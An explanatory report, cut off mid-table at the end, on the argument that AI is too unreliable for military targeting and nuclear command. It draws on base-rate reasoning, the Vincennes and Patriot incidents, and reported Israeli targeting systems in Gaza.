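# Unreliability arguments against AI in military targeting and nuclear command

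## What the argument says and where militaries use AI

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search surveillance footage, translate intercepted messages, suggest targets and advise commanders. The unreliability argument is that AI should not be used for tasks where it makes errors that people will not catch and cannot undo, such as those that cause a death or a nuclear launch. Critics point to software that misidentifies people and objects, loses accuracy in unfamiliar conditions and states falsehoods confidently. They doubt that requiring an officer's approval solves the problem, because officers short of time tend to accept the software's recommendations.

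Thorne writes in *Why the most dangerous AI may be the one we trust* that military AI can do catastrophic harm by being wrong while the people in charge trust it. The argument does not depend on the AI having hostile aims.

Most of the dispute concerns decision-support systems, software that analyses information and recommends targets or actions while a person formally makes the decision. Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once someone activates them, raise further objections. Diplomats and academics have spent years on autonomous weapons, and Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) argue in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* that this attention has overshadowed uses of AI that may matter more.

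### The four premises

The argument rests on four premises:

1. The system errs in the conditions in which the military uses it.
2. The people supervising it will not catch enough of the errors.
3. The resulting harm is grave and often irreversible.
4. No available safeguard closes the gap.

All four have to hold for the task in question. They might hold for picking out fighters in a crowded city but not for scheduling truck repairs, so each task needs its own evidence.

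To show that a system errs in the conditions of use, a critic needs error rates from the field or from trials that resemble it. Accuracy on tidy test images is poor evidence either way. Realistic trials are hard to run, however. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) explains that engineers struggle to apply formal proofs of correctness to probabilistic software, and that the simulations and operational tests they use instead give only a partial picture. The best evidence against the premise would be a trial in which the system made fewer mistakes than the people it would replace. Frank Whitworth claimed something close to this as director of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Nadibaidze and colleagues quote him as saying that the agency's models "meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance". In Democracy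 Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, spoke of a baseline accuracy and reliability of 30 to 60%. Neither statement settles much, because Whitworth was describing his own agency's models and Khlaaf named no system or test for her range.

The presence of a supervisor does not show that errors are caught. Useful evidence would include how long reviewers spend on each recommendation, whether they have any information besides the machine's output, and how often they reject recommendations that are wrong. Khlaaf cites an Associated Press investigation of the Israeli military's use of a language model to translate Arabic intercepts. According to the investigation, the model confused a word for "payment" with "payload", and people ended up on a target list as a result. Somebody noticed that error,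 which is evidence that checking can work, but without a count of the errors nobody noticed, it does not show how often supervisors catch them.

Hardly anyone disputes that the harm is grave when the task is choosing whom to strike. Militaries also use decision support for maintenance and supply, where a mistake may only cause delay, although Nadibaidze and colleagues warn that such decisions can have a cascading effect on later uses of force. A stage between recommendation and consequence at which people can still reverse course would count against the premise. Defenders also reply that withholding a useful tool may lead to deaths. Slow or tired analysts misidentify people too, and the resulting deaths are equally irreversible. Irreversible harm is therefore a reason to keep AI out only if people would do no worse without it.

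The premise about safeguards would fail if a military adopted some measure and showed that fewer errors got through afterwards. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) proposes several: written criteria for when and where a commander may use a system, qualifications for operators, repeated certification of whole units, an AI safety officer in each unit, and a log of incidents. It concludes that the weaknesses of these systems "are not necessarily reasons to avoid" them altogether. The measures look sensible, but the paper offers no trial of how many errors they would stop. Gaps in the existing rules support the critics. *AI Decision Support Systems* (Rosen and Anderson-Samways) points out that Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, does not cover software that analyses intelligence or recommends targets.

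### From sensor data to damage assessment

Targeting is a chain of steps that leads from raw observation to an attack and then to an assessment of its effects. Militaries divide the chain in different ways. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive story that the civilian-harm monitor Airwars made with the AI Now Institute, follows one fictional attack from beginning to end. The attack uses types of software that the two groups say advanced militaries already have.

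The chain begins with sensor data, such as satellite pictures, drone video, phone records and intercepted messages. Analysts cannot look at all of it, so software scans it for anomalies. In the story, the software flags twelve sites in a month, including a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go.

Identification means deciding who or what the sensors have found. A phone enters the area around the community centre and sends a text. The analyst cannot read the dialect, the duty translator is unavailable, and the machine translation contains the words "launching soon". Software matches the phone to a 30-year-old man called Christo and uses his posts, his contacts and his movements past hacked street cameras to score how likely he is to belong to the opposing army. He scores seven out of ten, which is enough for the system to class him as a member.

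Nomination turns an identified person into a proposed target. The analyst has three minutes to check the evidence behind the score, skips some of it and confirms the nomination. Software can also recommend a weapon or rank targets at this stage.

A commander gives the approval. People usually mean this step when they speak of a human in the loop, an arrangement in which a person must approve an action before anyone carries it out. In the story, unit command quickly approves and sends a surveillance drone.

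The strike also uses image recognition software, which labels four people loading crates in the drone's feed as military-aged males based on their size and gait. The analyst urges an attack before the trucks leave.

After the strike, staff assess what it destroyed and whom it killed. AI can help by comparing images from before and after. But if the assessors accept the original label without checking it, a civilian mislabeled as a fighter is recorded as a dead fighter, and the mistake never comes to light. Human Rights Watch makes the related point that an inference's unreliability may be invisible both when it is used and in later reports.

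Much of the work of targeting happens before a commander sees the file. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate that intelligence personnel do 85 to 90% of that work, and in the Airwars story each step starts from the previous step's output. This worries engineers because errors can compound. If five steps are each right 95% of the time, and no step corrects an earlier one, the whole chain is right about 77% of the time. A well-run chain should do better, because a second source can expose a mistake in the first. Critics constructed the Airwars story, and every check in it fails in turn, so it illustrates how errors could accumulate but not how often they do.

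The kind of output also matters. Some systems only organise and display data, others make predictions (such as where a unit will move), and others recommend a course of action. An officer given a ranked list of targets has much less left to work out than one given a map of vehicles.

### Nuclear warning, advice and orders

Nuclear command and control consists of the sensors, communications, procedures and people through which a state detects nuclear attack and orders or withholds the use of its own weapons. States could use AI at three points in this system.

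Warning systems use satellites and radars to look for launches, and their software has to tell a missile from a reflection or a fault. AI could also search wider intelligence for signs that an adversary is preparing for war. This second task is much harder. Probasco and colleagues think software can predict a ballistic missile's path well, because the missile obeys known physical laws, but they are far more sceptical of predictions about what people will decide to do. No state has ever detected a real nuclear missile attack, so developers have no real example to train a system on.

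AI could advise leaders by summarising the intelligence, estimating how an adversary would respond to each option and suggesting which to take. It could also help transmit orders by managing communications traffic or watching for intrusions. The danger there would be that a genuine order arrives late or not at all, or that a false one gets through.

The United States and China jointly stated in 2024 that AI should not have the authority to launch nuclear weapons (Keating, 2026, *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*). That commitment concerns the final decision, but the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* places the harder problem earlier, in the false confidence leaders may have in the information they receive.

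### Classifiers, generative models and how they go wrong

Militaries do most of this work with two kinds of software. A classifier sorts data into categories, such as tank or truck, member or non-member. A generative model produces new content, usually text. The best-known generative models are large language models, the technology behind chatbots. They are a type of foundation model, which developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks.

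A classifier's characteristic error is the false positive, a person, object or event that it wrongly flags as the thing it is meant to detect. How much this matters depends on the base rate, which is how common the thing is. Suppose a town has 100,000 adults, of whom 1,000 are fighters, and a classifier detects 90% of the fighters and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It flags 900 fighters and 4,950 other people, so only about 15% of those flagged are fighters. The classifier still labels about 95% of the adults correctly, and a vendor could truthfully advertise that accuracy. If it wrongly flagged only 1% of the non-fighters, about 48% of those flagged would be fighters.

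A generative model's errors can be harder to score because it has no fixed set of answers. Its false but plausible statements are called hallucinations. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, that US forces received an intelligence report in spring 2026, during the war with Iran, of a Chinese ship carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. According to *US military AI blunder*, a Hindustan Times summary of the CNN report, a chatbot had wrongly identified the cargo, and officials found the error when military aircraft were already in the air.

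Both families are prone to brittleness, a sharp loss of accuracy in conditions unlike those they were trained or tested on. Probasco and colleagues give the example of software that finds flooded buildings in overhead images. A model trained on pictures of Houston would not necessarily work in Germany, where the landscape looks different. The problem is worse in war because an enemy has good reason to look different from the training data.

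The remaining two terms describe people. Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, either by following wrong advice or by missing what the machine did not flag. Keating calls the ship incident a textbook case. The label fits the analyst, who asked the chatbot about the intelligence and then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard report. It fits less well for the officers further along, because they took the report for ordinary intelligence and seem to have learned of the AI's part only on closer review. Until they knew, they could not discount the report as a machine's work.

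Algorithm aversion is the opposite failure, rejecting a machine's advice even when it is correct. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) notes that the US Navy instructs F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch from a carrier, because the flight computer sets the climb more reliably than they can. A pilot who distrusted the computer and took over would make a crash more likely. Training that only teaches suspicion of machines would therefore prevent some accidents but cause others.

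### Two rules of war

Two rules of international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, are relevant to nearly every case. Distinction requires attackers to tell civilians and civilian objects from fighters and military objectives, and to attack only the latter. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage the attacker anticipates.

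Neither rule requires perfection. An attacker must do everything feasible to verify a target, and what is feasible depends on circumstances, so a strike on the wrong person is not automatically unlawful. Human Rights Watch adds that a military choosing a faster method of attack should not then cite lack of time as an excuse for skipping checks, a limit that matters for AI.

Software is also poorly suited to judging proportionality. Dorsey, in *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026), describes proportionality as a contextual, qualitative judgement that heavy reliance on computational models can displace. Hehir, in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (2026), points out that commanders assess proportionality strike by strike, so a thousand strikes in a day could each be lawful and together kill thousands of civilians. This problem would remain even if the systems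 were perfectly accurate, so it is a separate objection from unreliability.

### Who makes the argument and who resists it

The AI Now Institute and Airwars make the most technical version of the case. Khlaaf, a safety engineer who worked in defence and aviation before joining OpenAI, considers the distinction between decision support and autonomous weapons superficial in practice, because people under pressure approve what the software proposes. Human Rights Watch wants an immediate moratorium on AI as the basis for targeting decisions until states guarantee, among other things, reliability and meaningful human control. Some people with military experience share the worry. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to ask where their data came from, and that AI makes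 it much easier to be confident while seeing less of the source.

Resistance comes mainly from defence ministries, their suppliers and analysts who favour adoption with conditions. They dispute different premises. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, responds to the worry about supervision by insisting that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot. Whitworth disputes the premise about errors with his claim about human-level performance. Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, concedes more to the critics than either man, agreeing that placing a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security. She disagrees with them about safeguards. Militaries can control equipment testing and user training to a degree that few civilian employers can, and she thinks they could manage automation bias better than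 the commercial sector does.

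## The USS Vincennes and the Patriot: errors before machine learning

The US armed forces have trained people to supervise automated weapons for decades, so their record is a fair test of Kahn's view that militaries can manage automation bias. Critics of military AI often cite two cases. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, which carried the Navy's Aegis combat system, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. In 2003 the Army's Patriot missile system shot down two allied aircraft during the invasion of Iraq.

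The software in both systems applied rules that people had written and did not learn from data as modern AI does. Both systems track objects by radar and can label each one friend, unknown or hostile, based on its position, speed and emissions, and on its response to an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded radio signal that prompts an aircraft's transponder to reply. In certain modes, both can fire without further human action. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy paper, lists them among the precedents for AI weapons.

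### Three friendly-fire incidents in Iraq

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in the invasion. The Patriot was assigned to stop ballistic missiles, not aircraft, although crews could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. The crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were protecting, and none caused any damage.

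The errors involved friendly aircraft:

- **RAF Tornado.** The aircraft was returning to Ali Al Salem Air Base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, when a Patriot battery shot it down and killed its two crew.
- **US Air Force F-16.** A Patriot system mistakenly tracked the fighter, which bombed a radar in response, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. The attackers believed the battery was an enemy missile site. Nobody was hurt.
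- **US Navy F/A-18.** On 2 April two Patriot missiles hit the aircraft of Lieutenant Nathan White as he returned to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk, The Register (2004) reported. He died instantly.

The Board's full report is classified. Its public summary indicates that the Patriot classified one of the two downed aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile, but it does not specify which was which or how long either crew had to decide. According to MIT Technology Review, the computers' conclusions appear to the crew as icons on a screen, so these crews presumably saw the symbol for an incoming missile. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) quotes Army guidance from 2002 warning that the time for decisions about ballistic missiles is "very limited". It also reports that in some of the incidents the Patriot was in a semi-automatic mode,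 and a person confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified track.

Soon after the incidents, Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told the Los Angeles Times that, with Iraq's air force grounded, there was no reason ever to fire at an aeroplane (*Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*). His advice was sound, but it could not help a crew whose system had mislabelled an aeroplane as a missile.

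Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the 30 days the Board examined, so the Patriots shot down about one aircraft for every 20,000 flights. The batteries made only eleven engagements, nine against missiles and two against aircraft. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put the friendly-fire rate at 18% of engagements and called it unacceptable. Both rates are correct. They differ so much because the base rate of enemy missiles was low, with more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and the Patriots had engaged them all, the same two mistakes would have been about 0.2% of engagements.

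### What the inquiries blamed

Ivor Caplin, the British defence minister, attributed the loss of the Tornado to a "system error" linked to a failure of the aircraft's IFF. According to The Register, he also said the US troops were inexperienced, relied heavily on technology and lacked equipment that could have helped them recognise the aircraft. The British board of inquiry found that the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought a better picture of the surrounding airspace would probably have let the crew identify the Tornado as friendly even without a working IFF.

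The Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions about the whole campaign. The military's Mode IV IFF performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Data did not flow reliably between air-defence systems, which could leave a battery "very much alone". The Board also criticised the Patriot's software, displays and procedures. The system ran largely automatically and the Army had trained operators to trust it, which suits a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft. According to an Army briefing covered in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), some of the officers' skills in tracking aircraft had also atrophied because their training had focused on ballistic missiles for twelve years.

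This is close to what the unreliability argument predicts. A system operated in conditions unlike those its designers had in mind and produced false positives, and people acted on them. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* concludes that automation and its speed were probably enough to cause the Tornado's loss, although other systems might have prevented it had they not failed. The F-16 case fits less well because the Patriot's crew approved nothing. The people in the aircraft fired after misidentifying the battery.

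The F/A-18 shootdown is the most direct evidence on whether safeguards work. Breaking Defense reports that the Army had by then introduced measures intended to put people firmly in control, and the crew still shot the aircraft down. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who worked on the Patriot for 35 years, argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. But the two shootdowns were only ten days apart, which gave the Army time to change procedures but hardly enough to retrain crews. The incident therefore shows that an order to keep humans in charge can fail, though it provides little evidence about what better training would achieve.

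### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats in the southern Persian Gulf when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civilian airport. The flight to Dubai was 27 minutes late. It stayed inside its assigned air corridor, though more than three miles from the centre line, and did not answer the ship's radio warnings. About seven minutes after take-off, two of the ship's missiles hit it.

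Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis worked correctly and identified the aircraft as civilian and ascending. The official investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports only the part about ascending. According to its report, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Aegis never classified the aircraft as civilian. Ships had standing orders to treat every track originating in Iran as "unknown assumed enemy", and this one began with that designation. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify aircraft types.

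The system had recorded data suggesting that the aircraft was an airliner. Investigators reconstructed the data from the ship's tapes and compared it with what the crew remembered.

| | Aegis data | What crew members reported or recalled |
|---|---|---|
| IFF reply | Mode III, code 6760, throughout | Mode II, code 1100, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Altitude | Climbing steadily, to 12,950 feet at missile launch | Descending in the final minute, with several estimates between 6,000 and 8,000 feet |
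| Speed | About 385 knots at launch | As high as 450 knots |

The IFF reply did not prove the aircraft was civilian, because military aircraft can use Mode III too, and the Navy had seen Iranian ones do so. The steady climb along a commercial route was better evidence that it was.

The F-14 identification seems to have started when an operator attached a real signal to the wrong aircraft. The identification supervisor had a separate IFF console that did not automatically follow a selected aircraft as it moved. He selected the Airbus at take-off and left the console's listening area near the airport for almost 90 seconds while the plane flew towards the ship. The Mode II reply he received could have come from a military aircraft on the ground there, and unusual atmospheric conditions helped to carry it. The supervisor announced a possible F-14, and another operator typed that label onto the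 large shared display. The captain and his senior officers then saw the operators' guess displayed alongside accurate radar data.

An officer suggested to the captain, Will Rogers, that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised his hand in acknowledgement. On the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, a crew member recalled judging the same track to be a routine Iranian passenger flight. But the Vincennes, unlike the Sides, was in a gun battle. One of its guns had jammed, and it was turning so sharply that books and equipment fell from the consoles. Rogers was concentrating on the boats and had less than four minutes between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire.

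In the last 20 to 30 seconds before that decision, a petty officer began reporting that the aircraft was descending, though his own console would have shown it climbing. The large displays could not show altitude, and Rogers's main air-defence adviser passed on the reports without checking the console in front of him. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which a person convinced of one story unconsciously distorts whatever does not fit it. Investigators also considered a simpler possibility, that the petty officer had confused altitude with range, which was decreasing. One crew member remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which matched the plane's altitude 33 seconds after the missiles struck, as it fell.

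Senior officers disagreed about whether attention to the correct data would have saved the flight. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired had he relied on the computer's information alone. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the final report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Crowe thought the crew would probably have acted the same way even without the F-14 label, because an approaching, silent, unidentified aircraft would still have counted as a possible attacker, and 13,000 feet was low enough for it to attack. If Crowe was right, the rule that presumed hostility was a more decisive weakness than anyone's misreading of a screen.

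All three were senior US officers judging the conduct of US forces, and Crowe had a particular reason for embarrassment. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that he had first told the public that the plane was diving, flying at more than 500 miles per hour and outside its normal corridor. The ship's own message after the attack had repeated the mistaken altitude, speed and F-14 identification. The machine's recordings showed that the human account was wrong, which is an argument for systems that keep good logs.

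### Training, doctrine and interface

Kahn and colleagues compare the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis. The systems do similar things, and both offer manual, semi-automatic and automatic modes, but the two services managed them differently. Army guidance made automatic engagement the default, training emphasised rote drills, and success in the 1991 Gulf War encouraged trust in the system. The Navy assigned several qualified sailors to identify each track and taught them that equipment could fail. Kahn and colleagues conclude that organisations using the same technology can build in a bias towards either the machine or the person. They recommend qualification standards for users, consistent interfaces and regular policy reviews.

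The Patriot half of this is persuasive, since the Defense Science Board independently blamed an operating philosophy that favoured trust in the software. The evidence about Aegis is weaker. The training manual they quote on unreliable IFF equipment dates from 1991, three years after the shootdown, so it cannot show what the Vincennes crew had learned. Its advice is also not especially cautious, because sailors must assume a contact is an enemy if time is short and no correct reply arrives. The crew also did not reject a recommendation from Aegis, as they would have in a clear case of algorithm aversion. The identification supervisor accepted a reading from one device too readily, and others then failed to consult a better reading from another device. We also cannot tell from two incidents how common either failure is. That requires experiments, such as the one on West Point cadets in *What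 is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026).

Other writers put more responsibility on the people who build these systems. *Machine Failing* (2024), which includes both the Vincennes and the 2003 Patriot incidents among its case studies, traces military accidents to flaws in software development and procurement. It describes an earlier Patriot failure in which the computer lost precision after running for too long. Specialists had written a patch but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to go so long without restarting the machine. Better discipline in the unit would not have fixed the fault. Americans for Responsible Innovation also regards brittleness as a design problem and wants certification before the military awards a contract, because the conditions for oversight are largely fixed once a system is in use.

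The Vincennes case supports both sides. Crowe recommended a design change so that the large displays would show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. Crist ordered a change to doctrine, correcting the guidance that presumed every track from Iran hostile. Either change might have helped, and neither required more accurate sensors.

### Whether the Vincennes weakens the argument

Defenders of automation can fairly point out that the radar was right, that the people were wrong, and that Fogarty thought relying on the computer's data might have prevented the attack. Keeping machines out of such decisions would have left Rogers with the same frightened crew and less information. The case therefore weakens any version of the unreliability argument that treats human judgment as the safe alternative.

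The Vincennes case does not weaken the premise that supervisors fail to catch errors, because sailors who could not take in correct altitude readings during a gun battle would have been unlikely to spot incorrect ones. Critics usually explain such failures by saying that people defer to machines, but the case shows that stress, poor displays and trust in colleagues can defeat human review even when nobody is deferring to software. Training people to be more sceptical of the machine would not have helped Rogers, because he needed someone to read the console again.

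Aegis measured the aircraft's height, speed and position accurately, but the crew had to identify it. The Patriot's software made the identification itself and got it wrong twice. Systems that score people as likely fighters or pick out vehicles in drone video also have to identify what they detect, so the accuracy of Aegis's radar is little reason to trust them.

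## Gaza: how Lavender, the Gospel and Where's Daddy were reported to work

Israel's war in Gaza began after Hamas-led militants attacked southern Israel on 7 October 2023, killing around 1,200 people and abducting about 240. The Israeli military has said it used AI to find many of its targets. Much of what the public knows about how it did this comes from Yuval Abraham, a journalist based in Jerusalem. In November 2023, +972 Magazine's *A mass assassination factory* described the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which recommends buildings to bomb. +972 Magazine's *Lavender* (2024) described Lavender, which scores people on how likely they are to be militants, and Where's Daddy?, which alerts officers when a marked person arrives home. All three are decision-support systems, because a person still has to approve each attack.

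The first investigation drew on seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community, and the second on six intelligence officers who had served in the war and used AI to generate targets. Abraham named none of them. Fortune (2024) reported that +972 shared the officers' accounts with the Guardian, so the Guardian's parallel report shows that a second newspaper found the accounts credible, but it adds no new witnesses.

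A former chief of staff praised the target-production system in an on-the-record interview, and an intelligence commander explained the scoring method in a lecture. The claims about error rates, rushed approvals and limits on civilian deaths come from the unnamed officers. Not all of these officers were hostile to the software. One senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. The military denies that it kept a kill list and says that an analyst independently examines every target.

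### The Gospel: buildings

In 2019 the military created a Targets Administrative Division, with hundreds of officers and soldiers, to produce targets faster using AI. The Gospel processes surveillance data, whose exact sources are not public, to recommend sites to attack. One of Abraham's sources said it handled more data than tens of thousands of intelligence officers could. The recommended sites include private homes where suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, live. Senior Hamas leaders usually go into tunnels when fighting starts, so many of these homes belonged to junior members.

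A person looks at each recommendation before an attack, but a former intelligence officer said the reviewer "need not spend a lot of time" on it. A former member of the division said that staff followed a checklist, had no time to study a target in depth and felt that their superiors judged them by the number of targets they produced. The file on each home states how many civilians an attack would probably kill. Commanders set a limit on that number, and officers could act on every file below it.

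Human Rights Watch (2024) wrote that the Gospel identifies several categories of structure, including "power targets". These are high-rises and public buildings that, according to Abraham's sources, the military bombed to make civilians put pressure on Hamas. Abraham, however, used those categories to sort everything that Israeli aircraft had struck, and his article does not establish that the Gospel proposed the power targets.

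The best-known figure about the Gospel comes from Aviv Kochavi, the former chief of staff, who told the Israeli news outlet Ynet that the military had at times created 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the 11-day war of May 2021 "the machine produced 100 targets in one day". Taken literally, this would be a 730-fold increase, but Kochavi was comparing slow years with days of war, and his "machine" seems to include the division's staff as well as the software. A lecturer interviewed by the American broadcaster NPR estimated that the Gospel could produce about 200 targets in 10 to 12 days, while 20 officers might produce 50 to 100 in 300 days. That would make the software roughly 50 to 120 times faster.

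The number of attacks rose far less. The military said it had struck 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, or about 430 a day. It averaged between 100 and 190 a day in its four previous major operations in Gaza. The more important change may have been how long the bombing could continue. Intelligence sources told Abraham that in 2014 and 2021 the air force had run out of targets of military value after a few weeks or less. Software that keeps adding targets removes that limit, and if its error rate stays the same, the number of mistakes grows with the number of targets.

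According to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023), the military claims that the Gospel has helped it find enemy fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties, but critics call the system unproven at best. Abraham's sources gave no error rate for the Gospel, so the debate about accuracy has focused on Lavender.

### Lavender: people

Lavender started from a set of people whom Israeli intelligence already regarded as militants. A machine-learning program found characteristics they shared and then searched for the same characteristics in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. Almost everyone received a score from 1 to 100. Officers set the threshold above which a person became a potential target.

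The characteristics are not public. The closest thing to a description is a 2021 book on military AI by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, whom Human Rights Watch names as Yossi Sariel. The book explains how to build a "target machine" and gives examples of what might raise a person's score, such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months or moving house often. Sariel wrote that people would choose the characteristics at first and the software would later find its own. He did not mention Lavender, so the examples show how a senior officer thought such a system should work but do not prove what Lavender used.

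In earlier wars, officers reserved attacks on private homes for senior commanders. For each commander, they had to cross-check evidence of his role, find his address and learn when he was there. After 7 October, Abraham's sources said, the army decided that every member of Hamas's military wing could be targeted at home. That meant tens of thousands of people. B. said Israel had not routinely tracked the junior members before the war.

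Four of the officers said that Lavender had marked about 37,000 people. B. called this the peak, because the number depended on the threshold. On days with too few targets, he said, officers attacked people with lower scores. At times the army also defined a Hamas operative more broadly, and the software then marked police officers and civil defence workers. Another source, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry whom he did not consider militants. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) argues that such choices matter because a model that looks for men of fighting age connected to someone in Hamas's political, military or administrative apparatus reveals little about whether attacking those men is lawful.

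The army treated Lavender as an auxiliary tool until about two weeks into the war. The sources said that after a check of its accuracy, the army told officers to treat its marking of a target much like an order, without examining the reasons or the raw intelligence. The only remaining check was to listen for a man's voice, because Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women in their military wings. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and checked dozens a day.

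At that speed, one officer could clear all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Spending ten minutes on each name would take about 6,200 hours, or roughly ten days for 50 people working 12-hour shifts. An army with hundreds of people assigned to producing targets could probably have done that, but only by attacking more slowly or moving staff from other work. Another officer defended the short check, saying that a junior militant did not justify the time and that in war one had to accept the machine's margin of error and the resulting civilian deaths.

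B. said the most common mistake occurred when a militant gave his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man, and the software treated the new user as the militant. The check for a male voice could not detect this. Officers also said Lavender marked militants' relatives and people who shared a militant's name and nickname. Most of these people would also pass the voice check.

### Where's Daddy?: the time and place

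To strike a person on Lavender's list, the air force also needed a location. Surveillance systems linked people to their family homes, and officers then entered names into tracking programs. One of these, Where's Daddy?, followed the marked people and alerted a targeting officer when one of them entered his house. The officer then marked the house for bombing. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military used a tool with this function but could not confirm any other technical details.

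According to the sources, the first names in the tracking system included members of Hamas's elite Nukhba force and everyone who had entered Israel on 7 October. Within weeks the system covered everyone Lavender had marked. One officer said he had added about 1,200 people on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

Two officers said commanders set limits on civilian deaths in advance. One said an attack on a junior militant was allowed to kill up to 20 civilians, and the other said up to 15. The army had previously allowed none for targets of that rank. The sources said it authorised more than 100 civilian deaths in attacks on some battalion and brigade commanders. B. said the limit for junior militants fell to five after the first week, which made attacks difficult when a whole family was at home, and later rose again. Three sources said the air force attacked junior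 militants only with unguided bombs, which could destroy the whole house, to save expensive ones.

These limits made misidentification more deadly. If Lavender marked the wrong man, the rules could allow an attack to kill up to 20 of his relatives and neighbours even though no militant was there. Abraham also reported mistakes unrelated to Lavender's scores. Software miscalculated the number of civilians in a house, and several times a bomb hit a home when the target was somewhere else, because nobody had checked in real time.

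The officers gave conflicting accounts of the timing. Some said that the army approved general use of Lavender about two weeks into the war and began tracking everyone on its list some weeks after the first entries. Another officer, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs. If E. is right, the bombing ended at about the time others say Lavender came into general use, and Lavender would account for far fewer deaths. Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the military used any of these tools, so its research cannot resolve the disagreement.

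### What the accuracy check measured

According to the sources, the 90% figure comes from a check that intelligence staff carried out before the army approved Lavender for general use. They manually examined a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and concluded that it was right about their affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases. Because the sample included only people Lavender had selected, it could not show how many militants Lavender had missed or what share of civilians it flagged.

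The check also depended on what the staff counted as a correct identification. Abraham wrote that the other 10% were not members of Hamas's military wing. But his sources described a check of affiliation with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's government and employed police officers and civil defence workers. If the staff counted these employees as correct identifications, more than 10% of the people on the list were not fighters. The staff could not ask those listed, so they presumably compared Lavender's output with other intelligence, which might have contained the same mistakes.

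The result applies to the threshold and conditions at the time. When officers lowered the threshold, they added people who resembled known militants less closely, and a larger share of them were probably civilians. Conditions also changed as people lost phones, shared them and fled their homes. The check did not cover later questions, such as whether the marked man was carrying the phone when the bomb fell. If the sample included women, the figure may be too pessimistic in one respect, because the voice check would afterwards have removed some of the errors.

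Chance adds a smaller uncertainty. If the staff examined 300 people and found 10% wrong, the true error rate for the whole list at that time would probably be between about 7% and 13%.

### From an error rate to a number of people

A 10 per cent error rate would mean that 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked. A post for West Point's Lieber Institute, which studies the law of war, used the same two numbers to argue that Lavender may have misidentified thousands of civilians as members of Hamas. The calculation assumes that the error rate from the early check still held when the list was at its longest. It also estimates how many people were wrongly marked, not how many were killed. None of Abraham's sources said how many of the 37,000 the military attacked, and one of them spoke of moving on to the next target with "another 36,000 waiting".

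A system can make thousands of mistakes even if it rarely mistakes a civilian for a militant. The false positive rate, the share of civilians wrongly flagged, depends on how many civilians the software examined. MERIP, a publication on the Middle East, puts Gaza's population at 2.3 million, half of them children. That leaves about 1.15 million adults, about 575,000 of whom would be men. Suppose that 40,000 of these men were militants, since Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza and Lavender also covered Islamic Jihad.

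| Group that Lavender scored | Civilians in the group | False positive rate that gives 3,700 errors |
|---|---|---|
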